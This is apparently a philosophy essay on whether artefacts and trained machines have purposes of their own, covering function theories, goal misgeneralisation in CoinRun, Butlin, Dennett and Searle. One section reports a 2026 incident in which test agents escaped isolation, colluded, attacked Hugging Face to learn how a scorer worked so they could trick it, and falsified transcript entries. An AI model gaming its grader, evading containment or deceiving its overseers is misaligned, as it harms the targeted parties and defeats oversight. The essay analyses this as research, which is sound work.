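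Ruth Millikan and Beth Preston explain purpose by history instead. Biologists say that hearts are for pumping blood, and one explanation is that hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood. Similarly, factories keep making screwdrivers because earlier ones turned screws and people wanted more of them. On this theory, what a thing is for depends on what earlier copies did that led people to reproduce them.

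Suppose an upholsterer uses a screwdriver to lever staples out of a chair. If the designer's intention determines a tool's function, the screwdriver is still for turning screws. For Houkes and Vermaas, the upholsterer has a plan of her own and good reason to think it works, and if she teaches it to her apprentices, removing staples becomes a function of the screwdriver relative to that plan. For Millikan and Preston, one upholsterer's habit doesn't affect the screwdriver's function. Such use would begin to affect it if factories kept making a certain screwdriver largely because upholsterers bought it for staples, even if nobody at the factory knew why it sold so well. An artefact could therefore acquire a function that neither its designer nor its manufacturer had in mind.

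Suppose a factory uses the wrong steel and produces 5,000 screwdrivers whose tips twist on the first screw. They are surely for turning screws, although none of them can do it. The designer's intention easily explains this. So does history, because earlier copies set the standard and the new ones need not meet it. (The thermostat that an electrician wired backwards is faulty for the same reason.) Houkes and Vermaas have more trouble, because once the tip has twisted, the buyer no longer has grounds for believing that this screwdriver turns screws. Their best answer is probably that the plan is justified for screwdrivers of that type.

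Explaining an artefact's function by its history is difficult when the artefact is a new invention. If the first screwdriver had a soft tip, there would be no earlier screwdrivers to make it count as defective. Preston accepts that a new kind of artefact has no proper function yet. Millikan allows it to get one from its maker's intention, which brings the designer back into the theory where there is no history to appeal to.

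Finally, an object's designer may be forgotten. We know what spoons are for without knowing who made the first one, but Roman dodecahedra are more of a puzzle. Archaeologists have found more than a hundred of these hollow bronze objects, which have a hole in each of their twelve faces, and no surviving text explains them. If either the designer's intention or the object's history determines its function, the dodecahedra have a function that nobody knows. On the historical view, the number of copies is a clue that they have one, since people rarely keep making things that are of no use to them. On the use-plan theory, there was presumably once a plan for using them, but nobody alive knows enough about it to ascribe a function to them.

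An argument Baker made against Dennett brings out another advantage of the historical theory. If a fault is a failure to do what somebody intended, a diseased heart isn't faulty unless somebody intended it to pump. But if hearts can be faulty without anyone's intentions, hearts and clocks seem to go wrong in different senses. On the historical theory, both can go wrong in the same sense, by failing to do what earlier copies did. Vermaas and colleagues prefer to keep two ways of describing artefacts, one that refers to a designer's reasons and one only to what the parts are for, because they find that people use both.

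### The sofa and the coat

A screwdriver's designer decides its shape directly, whereas someone who trains a machine decides only how to reward it, and the machine's internal settings change as a result. The outcome can therefore depart from what the designer wanted in two places.

A dog owner wants her sofa free of hair, so she scolds the dog whenever she catches it on the sofa. If the dog learns to jump down when it hears her key in the door, it fully meets her training criterion of not being caught, but the sofa is still covered in hair. Machine-learning researchers call this reward misspecification, meaning that the trainer has rewarded the wrong thing.

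But suppose she has only ever caught the dog when coming home in her coat. The dog may then learn to get down for people in coats. One morning she comes downstairs in a dressing gown, the dog stays where it is, and she scolds it. This time the dog also fails by the criterion, because it has learned something that only coincided with the criterion during training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. What the owner wanted, what she scolded and what the dog learned are now three different things.

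### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well trained programs cope with new levels. The program controls a figure that starts at the far left and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. The level ends when the figure dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

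Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps, and it became good at reaching the coin. They then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere the figure could reach. The agent still dodged obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end. The researchers ran similar experiments in three other games.

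| Game | What earned the reward in training | What changed at the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Touching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end | The coin could be anywhere within reach | Went to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Reaching the cheese, which was always in the top right corner | The cheese could be anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
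| Maze with a line | Reaching a yellow diagonal line | There was a red line and a yellow gem | Went to the yellow gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests, each of which used up a key, with twice as many chests as keys | There were twice as many keys as chests | Went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest |

It isn't obvious that the agent in the maze with a line made a mistake. "Go to the line" and "go to the yellow thing" fitted the training equally well, and Langosco and colleagues say that choosing the gem is a failure if the agent is meant to collect lines. A trainer who had never thought about yellow gems might not have meant either, so a designer's goal can be as unsettled as the goal a machine has learned.

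The experimenters also had intentions that "intended objective", their name for the trainer's reward, does not cover. They put the cheese in a fixed corner to find out whether the agent would learn to go to the corner rather than to the cheese. So although in one sense nobody intended the agent to head for an empty corner, the experimenters had set out to demonstrate just this sort of result.

### Did it have a different goal?

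When the coin moved, the agent still avoided the obstacles, which an agent that had simply stopped working would have hit. Langosco and colleagues take this retained skill as the mark of a changed goal. Their formal version of the idea compares two explanations of an agent's path through a game. In the first, the agent is maximising some reward, though not necessarily the trainer's. In the second, it is a device with a fixed set of responses to what is in front of it. By their definition, the agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little of the trainer's reward and the first explanation makes its path more probable than the second does.

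On a 20-by-20 grid, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading efficiently to the target's former location came from something goal-directed. For a path that wandered at random unless it hit a memorised route, the probability was only 0.07. But these paths were constructed by rule to be clear examples, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in a large environment. The formal test therefore shows that the definition works in easy cases, but for the agent in CoinRun we have to rely on its behaviour and on further experiments.

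One of these experiments helps identify the agent's goal. The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. If the wall was its goal, the agent should have stopped there or gone back to it. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept moving right.

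This supports "move right" over "go to the wall", but it makes the word "goal" slightly awkward. An agent that runs through the wall and carries on has no final condition to reach, and neither does the clock that Rosenblueth and colleagues refused to call purposeful. Unlike the clock, though, the agent waits, jumps and dodges in levels it has never seen, and all of this keeps it moving right. That seems enough for a goal in the thin sense, as a sailor can have the goal of heading west without any particular port in mind.

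It is harder to say that the whole system had this goal. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which helps train the actor by estimating how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues found that a visible coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. The estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, even though the actor ran through that wall.

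The coin may have had some influence on the actor. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would bump into it by chance, and their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than such an agent would. "It had learned to move right" is a good summary of the agent's behaviour, but it leaves out this possible influence.

The CoinRun example supports using "is for" for the maker's purpose and "seeks" for what the machine does. On this usage, the agent is for collecting coins but seeks the right-hand side. That is more natural than saying it seeks nothing, which follows from one account of "seeks", where a machine seeks a goal only if somebody made it to bring that goal about by correcting itself. Nobody made the agent to move right, and it doesn't correct itself towards the coin. Yet it avoids the monsters so carefully that it is hard to believe it seeks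 nothing.

Later experiments reduced the problem by varying the coin's position in training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the original result and then let the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level. The resulting agent went for the coin wherever it was. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports success with a different algorithm and without varying the coin's position in the rewarded levels, though its agent kept learning in the test levels, without any information about rewards there.

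These remedies are easy to apply in a small game. But somebody has to notice that the coin could be somewhere other than the right-hand end before they can vary one without the other, and the dog owner never thought about her coat.

### Can training give a machine its own purpose?

Like the first screwdriver ever made, a newly trained program has no earlier copies from which to get a function. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that its training can give it one. He starts from the theory that a part of an organism has the function for which natural selection favoured it. Persisting because of its effects isn't enough to give a thing a function. If a hose leaks gas that poisons anyone who tries to repair it, the leak will last, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in naming two processes that give rise to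 functions, natural selection and learning from feedback.

In both selection and training, something produces effects on its surroundings, and feedback from the surroundings determines which of its features last. Selection preserves traits in a population, and training preserves combinations of settings in a network. A preserved feature then has the function of producing the effect that preserved it.

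Butlin thinks having a goal takes more than this. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, learned by comparing its label for each picture with the correct one. Parts of it have functions, such as responding to pandas. But during training, its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next, so it could not learn to do one thing for the sake of something later.

A program that learns to play video games by reinforcement learning can do this. Butlin's main example uses Q-learning, in which the program keeps an estimate, Q, of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of

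R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here R is the reward it has just received, Q(s, a) is its old estimate for the action it took, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. The factor γ makes later rewards count for slightly less.

Suppose a player has to pick up a key, which scores nothing, before opening a chest worth 10 points. Let γ be 0.9 and let every estimate start at 0. After enough successes, the estimate for opening the chest rises to 10. The next time the program picks up the key, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for picking up the key also goes up. The program comes to pick up keys because doing so lets it open chests. Butlin thinks when this sort of explanation applies, the whole system has a goal, and not just parts with functions.

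It follows that two programs could make the same moves although only one of them has a goal. If engineers train a second program to copy the first, by showing it the correct move in each situation, it never learns what any move leads to. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent. He also holds that a program keeps its goals after training, whereas Kenton and colleagues generally don't count a frozen policy as an agent by itself. A thermostat has no goal on Butlin's account, because it has never learned anything.

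In CoinRun, training preserved the agent's habits because they led to the coin, and reaching the wall earned no reward. This account would therefore imply that the agent's goal is still reward from coins, and that it fails when it runs past one. Langosco and colleagues describe the same run as success at a different goal. A similar question arises about a frog that snaps at a pellet. Frogs have this reflex because it caught flies, but any small dark moving object triggers it.

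The two descriptions are compatible if they answer different questions. Butlin asks what would count as the system doing well, and he warns that his account doesn't describe what it is to have a goal in mind. Langosco and colleagues ask what the system will do next. If a goal is whatever behaviour is directed towards, "move right" fits that definition better, and Butlin's history explains something closer to what the whole agent is for.

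A critic could object that the machine's purpose still comes from its trainer. Nature has no plans, but the trainer chose the reward and the algorithm, and decided when to stop. Butlin agrees that every real form of learning comes either from natural selection or from design by intelligent agents, so methods of learning themselves have functions. He sees this as a further reason to believe that the results have standards of success, but the critic can see it as an admission that those standards come from the designer.

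Suppose a trainer means to give a network 10 points for each coin it collects but types a minus sign, and the network becomes expert at avoiding coins. It is a very bad coin collector if her intention determines its goal, but a very good coin avoider if its training does. The second description is a much better explanation of why the network takes a longer route whenever a coin is in its path. So training can give a system a standard that differs from what its trainer wanted.

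This does not fully answer the objection. A dog will work for biscuits because it already likes them, but a score of 10 matters to a network only in the sense that somebody wrote a rule for strengthening whatever led to high scores. Without the rule, 10 would be no better than −10. The trainer's purposes therefore explain why the network has a standard at all, even when they don't determine what that standard is. Similarly, I might have my career because of a teacher who wanted me to be a dentist, but it would not follow that I want to be one.

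### A motive that nobody gave them

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing many AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, on cybersecurity problems. Some of the problems were unintentionally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which concludes that the main motive for the attack seems to have been to understand how the automatic scorer worked.

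Nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to do this. It also differs from the first explanation people heard. OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The investigators had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026) explains in a short summary that the team took the agents' reasons for joining the attack from this written reasoning. The most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Others were to find solutions to particular tasks and to get shared resources.

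The agents' behaviour fits this explanation. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so it would have made little sense for them to search for genuine solutions. They also already had answers, but believed that the scorer would reject these because of how they had been obtained. As far as the investigators could tell, this belief was false. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, and the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

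The false belief is probably the best reason to attribute the motive to the agents. To explain the attack, we have to mention how the agents represented the scorer, not just what OpenAI wanted or how the scorer really worked. Similarly, we can't explain why a man is looking for scissors that his wife has thrown away without mentioning what he believes. Taylor complained that the torpedo had nothing like a belief to go with its supposed desire, but that complaint is much harder to make about these agents.

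There are also reasons for caution. An agent's written reasoning may not show what produced its behaviour. The investigators could not run experiments on the main model involved, and a small part of the activity was missing from their data. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, though the falsifications the investigators found were small tests. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that these relied on a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not notice the model lying, but were not confident that they would have caught it.

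The agents also did not all share one simple motive. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which one would not expect of a program that pursues only its own score. Wijk and colleagues mention a general inclination to help "peers". The LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes an agent that declined to take part and called another agent's actions malicious.

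Some of this may come from traits that OpenAI did want, such as persistence. A designer can want a machine to be persistent without wanting everything it does as a result. Reece (2026) quotes the company's own report, which found that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible, and that some took greater risks as they put in more effort. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls persistence valuable but warns that it can amplify misalignment.

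On Butlin's account, whether the agents had this goal would depend on how they were rewarded in training. Wijk and colleagues could not investigate that, because the terms of their inquiry excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

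## Does having a designer rule out having goals of one's own?

However OpenAI's agents came to be looking for information about the scorer, OpenAI built and trained them. Some people think that this alone shows that such machines have no goals of their own. Their argument depends on where a machine comes from, and not on how clever it is or what it does. *Artefacts* describes a version that goes roughly like this:

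1. People make machines to serve their own ends.
2. Everything a machine does, it does ultimately because of the way its makers designed and instructed it.
3. When a thing pursues something because of the way its maker designed it, the goal is the maker's and not the thing's.
4. So machines have no goals of their own.
5. This remains true if machines design other machines, however many generations go by, because people made the first ones.

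A defender of the second step can say that the agent in CoinRun ran past the coin because of the way people trained it, mistakes included, even though nobody told it to. The argument then depends on the third step, that where a goal came from decides whose goal it is. People don't judge each other's goals that way. Suppose a girl takes up the cello only because her parents want her to play in an orchestra. At sixteen she practises for four hours a day, though her parents are begging her to stop. The goal is now her own, even though it came from her parents.

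One could answer that the girl already had wants of her own when the lessons began, whereas a machine starts with none. That may be right, but the argument is about what machines lack, so it would apply equally to a machine that nobody had designed.

### Wanting milk and writing "milk"

The argument from origin often appears alongside Searle's distinction between kinds of intentionality. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something or directed at it. The term covers beliefs, such as the belief that it is raining, as well as intentions, such as a plan to buy an umbrella.

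When a woman who has run out of milk wants some, her wish is about milk, whether or not anyone else knows of it. Searle calls this original or intrinsic intentionality. The word "milk" on her shopping list is also about milk, but only because she and other people use those marks that way, so its intentionality is derived. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle thinks the meaning of words rests on the more basic intentionality of the mind or brain.

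Now suppose she says that a river wants to get to the sea. The river isn't about the sea, even in the derived way that her list is about milk. Searle calls such cases "as-if intentionality". Lavazza (2018) explains in *Human Beings and Robots* that in these cases something exhibits an intentionality it does not have. The list is therefore like healthy food, which has a real connection to an animal's health, while the river is like the smiling meadow. The 20 on a thermostat's dial is about a temperature in the derived way, but for Searle the thermostat "wants" 20 °C only in the as-if way.

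It doesn't follow from this that no artefact could have goals of its own, though it is easy to think so. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, shows why, using an example from the philosopher John Haugeland. An encyclopedia contains information only because people designed it for their own use. If somebody puts it into a computer that answers typed questions, it may seem like a person, but it is still a tool. A chess program has the goal of beating its opponent and may even set traps, but it also seems to be a tool or a toy. Dennett calls this a persuasive theme but says it isn't really an argument. The examples give no reason why the next machine, or the one after that, must be a tool too.

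### A coin detector in Panama

In 1985 Dennett, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and others were discussing how a mental state can misrepresent something. Dennett proposed starting with a very simple case, a vending machine that accepts a worthless metal slug as a coin. Fodor retorted that the case was irrelevant because Searle was right that artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett built his reply around the vending machine.

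The coin detector in an American soft-drink machine goes into a certain physical state, which Dennett labels Q, when somebody inserts a quarter. It sometimes also goes into Q for a slug, or rejects a good quarter. People call these mistakes, but the device is a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters-or-slugs, only because of the intentions of its designers, builders, owners and users, not because of anything inside it.

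Suppose somebody ships the detector to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines can't tell the two coins apart. In Panama the detector works exactly as it did before, but now it makes a mistake when it accepts a US quarter.

Dennett, following Millikan, thinks the timing of the change depends on why the machine is there. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, the machine is right the first time it accepts one. If it came to Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, although somebody may soon notice how useful it is and start using it. Where a device's purpose is unclear, Dennett doesn't think any deeper fact could settle what its states mean.

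Fodor and Searle can agree with all this, since for them it shows what derived intentionality is like. They disagree with Dennett when he says the same about people. He imagines transporting a man called Jones to a planet of "schmorses", animals that only a trained biologist with special equipment could distinguish from horses. When Jones looks at one, does he believe, wrongly, that he is seeing a horse or, rightly, that he is seeing a schmorse? Dennett's opponents think there is a fact about what Jones believes, even if nobody can find it out, but Dennett thinks there is no such fact if both interpretations work equally well.

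### The sleeper's robot

Dennett's other case bears more directly on the argument from origin. Suppose a woman wants to see the twenty-fifth century, and can do so only by sleeping in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy for more than four hundred years, and she can't count on distant descendants to supply it. She could build a fixed installation, but it couldn't move out of the way if somebody built a motorway through the site. So she designs a giant robot to carry the capsule, find fuel and keep away from danger.

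Because she will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans. It may meet other robots with the same mission, so she equips it to decide when to compete with them and when to form alliances. Some of its projects may take a century. Another robot might even persuade it to put a different mission ahead of its own.

According to the argument from origin, none of these plans is really the robot's. Dennett points out that people are in a similar position. On Richard Dawkins's account of evolution, organisms are "survival machines" for genes, which, like the sleeper, can't act quickly in their own interests. Just as the robot's plans can diverge from the sleeper's interests, people's interests can diverge from those of their genes, as when a couple decide not to have children. If the robot's goals aren't its own because they derive from the sleeper, then by the same reasoning people's goals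 aren't their own, because they derive from natural selection.

Hardly anyone who uses the argument from origin wants to conclude that people have no goals, so they must either reject its third step or find a relevant difference between people and the robot. Dennett rejects the third step. He thinks people's intentionality is real but derived, and that a robot's could be too. In his view, a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper.

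The robot example doesn't support that last claim. It gives a reason to think that a goal can come from elsewhere and still belong to the thing that has it, but no reason to think that Jones's belief is indeterminate, which is what Dennett wanted to show with the coin detector. Someone could accept what he says about origins and still hold that Jones believes one definite thing.

### Is natural selection a designer?

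An obvious reply is that natural selection doesn't design anything. The robot's goal derives from the sleeper's wish to reach 2401, but genes don't want anything, so people's goals can't derive from what their genes want. The third step is about makers, so on this view it applies to robots but not to people.

Dennett accepts that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but he argues that it can still favour a feature for one reason and not another. Hearts spread because they circulate blood, not because of the rhythm of their beating. Cells have enzymes that correct mistakes in making proteins, which helps keep the error rate down to about 1 in 3,000. Cells have these enzymes because what they remove are errors, even though the enzymes don't understand this. In a later paper, *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”*, Dennett discusses a Victorian critic's complaint that,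 on Darwin's theory, one can make a perfect machine without knowing how, which Dennett thinks is just what Darwin discovered.

This is a good reason to say that a heart can be for something although nobody designed it, as historical theories of function also hold. But it doesn't show that people have their goals on behalf of natural selection, because natural selection has no goals. So there is a difference between people and the robot, as the reply claims, but it is less clear that the difference matters. Suppose archaeologists found proof that visiting engineers had bred the first human beings to dig for gold, then lost interest and left. If the third step were true, this discovery would show that nobody had ever really wanted breakfast. It would be much more sensible to conclude that we had learned something strange about our history and that the third step was false.

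A better reply for Searle is that he never needed the argument from origin. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" he accepted that a man-made machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He denied only that running a program is enough to give a machine those powers. This separate argument would apply equally to a computer that nobody had designed.

It also helps Searle that "derived" can mean either depending on an interpreter or having a source. The word on the shopping list is about milk only because people use those marks to mean milk. The woman's wish for milk has a long evolutionary history, but nobody has to interpret it for it to be about milk. Dennett asks whether original and intrinsic intentionality are the same, and here they seem to differ, because a wish can be intrinsic, in that it needs no interpreter, without being original in the sense of having no source.

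In this respect the robot looks more like the woman than like her list. By 2300 everyone who knew what the robot was for may be dead, and the only person it serves is unconscious, but the robot is still looking for fuel. Searle would say that it only acts as if it had a goal. To defend this, he has to explain what is missing inside the robot, and it no longer matters that somebody designed it.

Fred Dretske, another of Dennett's opponents, thought that a machine's history does matter, but that it has to be the machine's own. He told Dennett that people could in principle create an artefact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it at the moment of creation. The machine would have to learn first, which is close to Butlin's view that training can give a program goals. Fodor objected that Dretske's theory needs a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its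 meaning and the period when it can be mistaken, and nothing marks where the first period ends. Dennett adds that if learning can give a state a meaning within one lifetime, selection should be able to do the same over the lifetime of a species. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to. The cuckoo doesn't know the reason for this, which is that the other chicks would compete for food.

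### Received natures

Aquinas would also have rejected the third step. If having a maker prevented a creature from having ends of its own, only God could have them. Yet for Aquinas, the inclination God gave a tree is still the tree's, as with the timbers of his self-building ship, and the reason and will God gave people are still theirs.

A clock differs from a tree because its purpose is foreign to its materials, not because it has a maker. Aristotle makes the same contrast with a wooden bed. The bed can rot from a cause that is partly inside it, but it rots because it is wood, not because it is a bed.

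On this view, an end that a thing receives is its own when it belongs to the nature the thing received. That seems right, but it doesn't help much with the robot unless we can tell a nature from an arrangement of parts. The robot's search for fuel affects almost everything about its design, from its wheels to its planning, so someone who doesn't share Aquinas's metaphysics may wonder why the robot doesn't have a nature just as the tree does.

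### Keeping oneself going

In 1790, Kant suggested a way to distinguish organisms from artefacts. According to *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025), he thought that both have an intricate order that is very unlikely to arise from the powers of matter alone, but that organisms also grow, repair themselves and reproduce. He explained these abilities by the way organisms are organised, with each part both a means and an end for the others. A tree's leaves feed its roots, and the roots supply the leaves with water. The wheels of a watch turn one another, but they do not make or repair one another.

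Kant was describing how people have to think about organisms, but later writers turned this into a claim about how organisms work. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, traces the modern version through a 2002 paper by Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela back to Jonas, who had complained that a torpedo has no needs. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde made it more exact in *Defining Agency* (2009), which sets three conditions that a system has to meet to be an agent.

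Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings by its own activity. A table, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it convenient to group them. In their view, people usually call robots agents for similar reasons. If every agent needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another, and so on without end. They therefore require a network of processes in which each one depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would tend to run down if isolated.

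An agent must also be the source of changes in how it interacts with its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues express this with three equations, where S is the state of the agent and E the state of its environment:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S)

The first two equations are symmetrical, with the agent and the environment each affecting the other under a set of conditions Q. In the third, the agent's own state changes some of those conditions, p, during a period T. Someone who dives off a cliff moves through the air in much the same way as someone who falls off it, but the diver's own muscles changed the conditions from standing on rock to falling.

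Finally, the agent must make these changes in accordance with a norm of its own. Parkinson's tremors come from the person's own body, but they aren't actions because they don't follow such a norm. A kitten being warmed by its mother does have a norm, since it needs to stay within a certain temperature range, but its mother is regulating its temperature. For Barandiaran and colleagues, norms come from what a system needs to continue existing. A cell can violate such a norm by failing to get enough food, and then it falls apart, whereas a planet can't violate the laws of nature. On this account, a purpose is intrinsic when pursuing it helps to maintain the system.

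The main example is a bacterium. The table also includes a wall thermostat and a robot that replaces its own worn parts from a box of spares.

| | Do its processes keep one another going? | Does it change how it interacts with its surroundings? | Does its own survival depend on success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, it can lie in a drawer for ten years and still work | Yes, it turns the heater on and off | No, it is no worse off in a cold room |
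| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes, its chemical reactions make and repair the cell | Yes, it changes how its flagella rotate | Yes, it dies without food |
| Robot that replaces its own parts | Only in part, since most of the parts last well enough in the box | Yes, it fetches and fits the spares | In part, though someone can usually restart it after a breakdown |

The bacterium has a purpose of its own, but a very simple one. It does not know where it is or where it is going. It can detect only whether the concentration of a chemical is rising or falling.

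A thermostat can sometimes contribute to its own survival. In an empty holiday cottage, it might stop a pipe from freezing and flooding the thermostat's wiring. That benefit is a lucky result of where somebody put the thermostat. It doesn't make the thermostat an agent, because the metal strip and switch would last just as well if they had never worked together.

The robot is a borderline case, and engineers could move it closer to the bacterium. They might build one that makes its own spare parts, and whose joints seize up and memory fades unless it keeps moving and recharging. Barandiaran and colleagues deny that an agent has to be alive, so they could accept that this robot had purposes of its own, even though people had designed every part of it. But if it also swept a warehouse floor, sweeping would be one of those purposes only if it helped keep the robot going.

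If Dennett's robot is organised in the right way, its search for fuel could be its own purpose. Protecting the sleeper, the only goal she cared about, would probably not be, because the robot could carry on just as well if she died in 2200.

The same test gives awkward results for animals. A Pacific salmon swims far upstream to spawn and then dies, so its last journey doesn't maintain the salmon. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for self-sustaining networks on other levels, such as habits and social groups, which may help explain why a person would risk drowning to save a stranger. But including these levels also makes it harder to say whose purpose is in question. Smoking, for example, is a habit that keeps itself going while it damages the smoker. Barrett finds the way writers of this school define value and norms problematically ambiguous.

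Nahas prefers to say that an agent pursues a way of life through many activities that fit together over its whole life cycle. Spawning clearly belongs to a salmon's way of life. But this standard is less exact, and someone could argue that a robot that spends four centuries finding fuel, avoiding motorways and negotiating with other robots has a way of life too.

Having a purpose of one's own also takes much less than having an intention, as the bacterium shows. *Artefacts* suggests that a machine which only handles symbols has at most a weak sort of intentionality, and that sensors and limbs would strengthen that intentionality. But it also suggests that full intentionality may require an inner life of hopes, fears and satisfactions. A self-maintaining robot would have something to lose, but it could lack such an inner life, in which case it would not mind the loss.

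### Steered rats and living batteries

Lynne Rudder Baker, who had argued in 1981 that computers can't act, later played down the difference between artefacts and natural objects. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, quotes a 2008 paper in which Baker lists things that are hard to classify, including computer programs that mutate, reproduce and compete, rats steered by electrodes in their brains, fuel cells in which microbes turn sugar into electricity, and viruses engineered to kill cancer cells. Baker expected the distinction to become fuzzier as technology advanced. She accepted that artefacts, unlike natural objects, are made for a purpose, but she denied that this makes them deficient in any way.

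Amie Thomasson supported this conclusion in her comments on the paper. Elsewhere she has argued that philosophers who doubt the reality of artefacts confuse real kinds with natural kinds. Koslicki (2018), in *Artifacts*, objects that both Baker and Thomasson exaggerate the power of human intentions to create things and distinguish them from one another. Some anthropologists go further than Baker. Daniel Miller, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sees little point in trying to systematically separate a natural world from an artefactual one.

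Baker's conclusion that artefacts are fully real doesn't imply that they have goals. A hammer can be as real as a hedgehog and still have none. But her examples do count against using a thing's origin to decide whether its goals are its own. The rat was born in the ordinary way and eats because it is hungry, but it turns left because an operator sent a signal. The microbes in the fuel cell take in sugar to stay alive, while the electricity is for running somebody's sensors. The virus is a harder case. It has no metabolism to keep going, so by the organisational test it probably had no purpose of its own even before the engineers changed it, although *Scientific American* made such viruses sound purposeful by comparing them to search-and-destroy missiles.

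## Could a better algorithm give a machine intentions?

A machine could have goals of its own, as a bacterium does by the organisational test, and still intend nothing. People who think present machines have no intentions often expect a better algorithm to supply them. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, such as long division. Whether a better algorithm could give a machine intentions depends on what "better" means.

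An algorithm can improve in accuracy, learning or organisation without improving in the other two. Three new models of thermostat illustrate these improvements. The first is more accurate, holding the room within a tenth of a degree of the setting, where the old model allowed two degrees. The second learns that the family comes down at seven and rewrites its own schedule so that the kitchen is warm by then. The third is better organised. It uses a model of the house to work out several ways to have the kitchen warm by seven, picks the cheapest and keeps to it through the night unless something goes wrong.

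Greater accuracy seems irrelevant to intention. An arrow from a better bow flies straighter, but it doesn't intend to hit the target any more than an arrow from a worse bow does. Learning and organisation are harder to dismiss as irrelevant.

### A stronger medicine

One quick argument is that no improvement of any sort could give a machine intentions. Its premise is that machines have purposes only by extrinsic denomination, as a medicine is called healthy only because of the animal it cures. Doubling the medicine's strength brings it no closer to being a healthy animal. Likewise, a better program may make a machine more useful for people's purposes without bringing it any closer to having purposes of its own.

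The conclusion follows if machines have purposes *only* in this way, but the two sides disagree about whether they do, so the argument gives a doubter no reason to change their mind. A word can also apply to one thing in both a derived and a primary sense. People often eat oysters alive, so a live oyster can be healthy in the derived sense, because it is good for the person eating it, and also healthy, or sick, in the primary sense, as an oyster.

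The comparison also depends on which improvement we consider. Doubling the strength of a medicine is like making a thermostat more accurate. But if the chemist could reorganise the medicine until it fed, grew and healed its own wounds, it would be an animal, and could itself be healthy. Anyone who wants to rule out machine intentions needs a separate argument that no change to a program could make a similar difference.

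### Thinking "I shall"

Baker, in *Why Computers Can't Act* (1981), gives an argument of this kind, based on how computers work and not on who made them:

1. To be an agent, a thing must be able to formulate intentions.
2. To formulate intentions, it must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.
4. So machines are not agents.

Berkich points out that this conclusion is weaker than the title, because machines might lack the perspective now and acquire it later. He therefore strengthens the third premise to say that machines *necessarily* lack it, as Baker goes on to argue.

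Baker treats the first premise as almost self-evident. For the second she relies on Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend to do something is to be disposed to think, with endorsement, "I shall do it". No name or description can replace the "I". Oedipus, for example, can sensibly demand that someone find the killer of Laius because he does not know that he himself is the killer. In *Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective*, Baker describes the first-person perspective as the one from which a person thinks of herself as herself, without using any name, description or pointing word. She also wrote in 1981 that having this perspective involves being conscious of one's thoughts as one's own.

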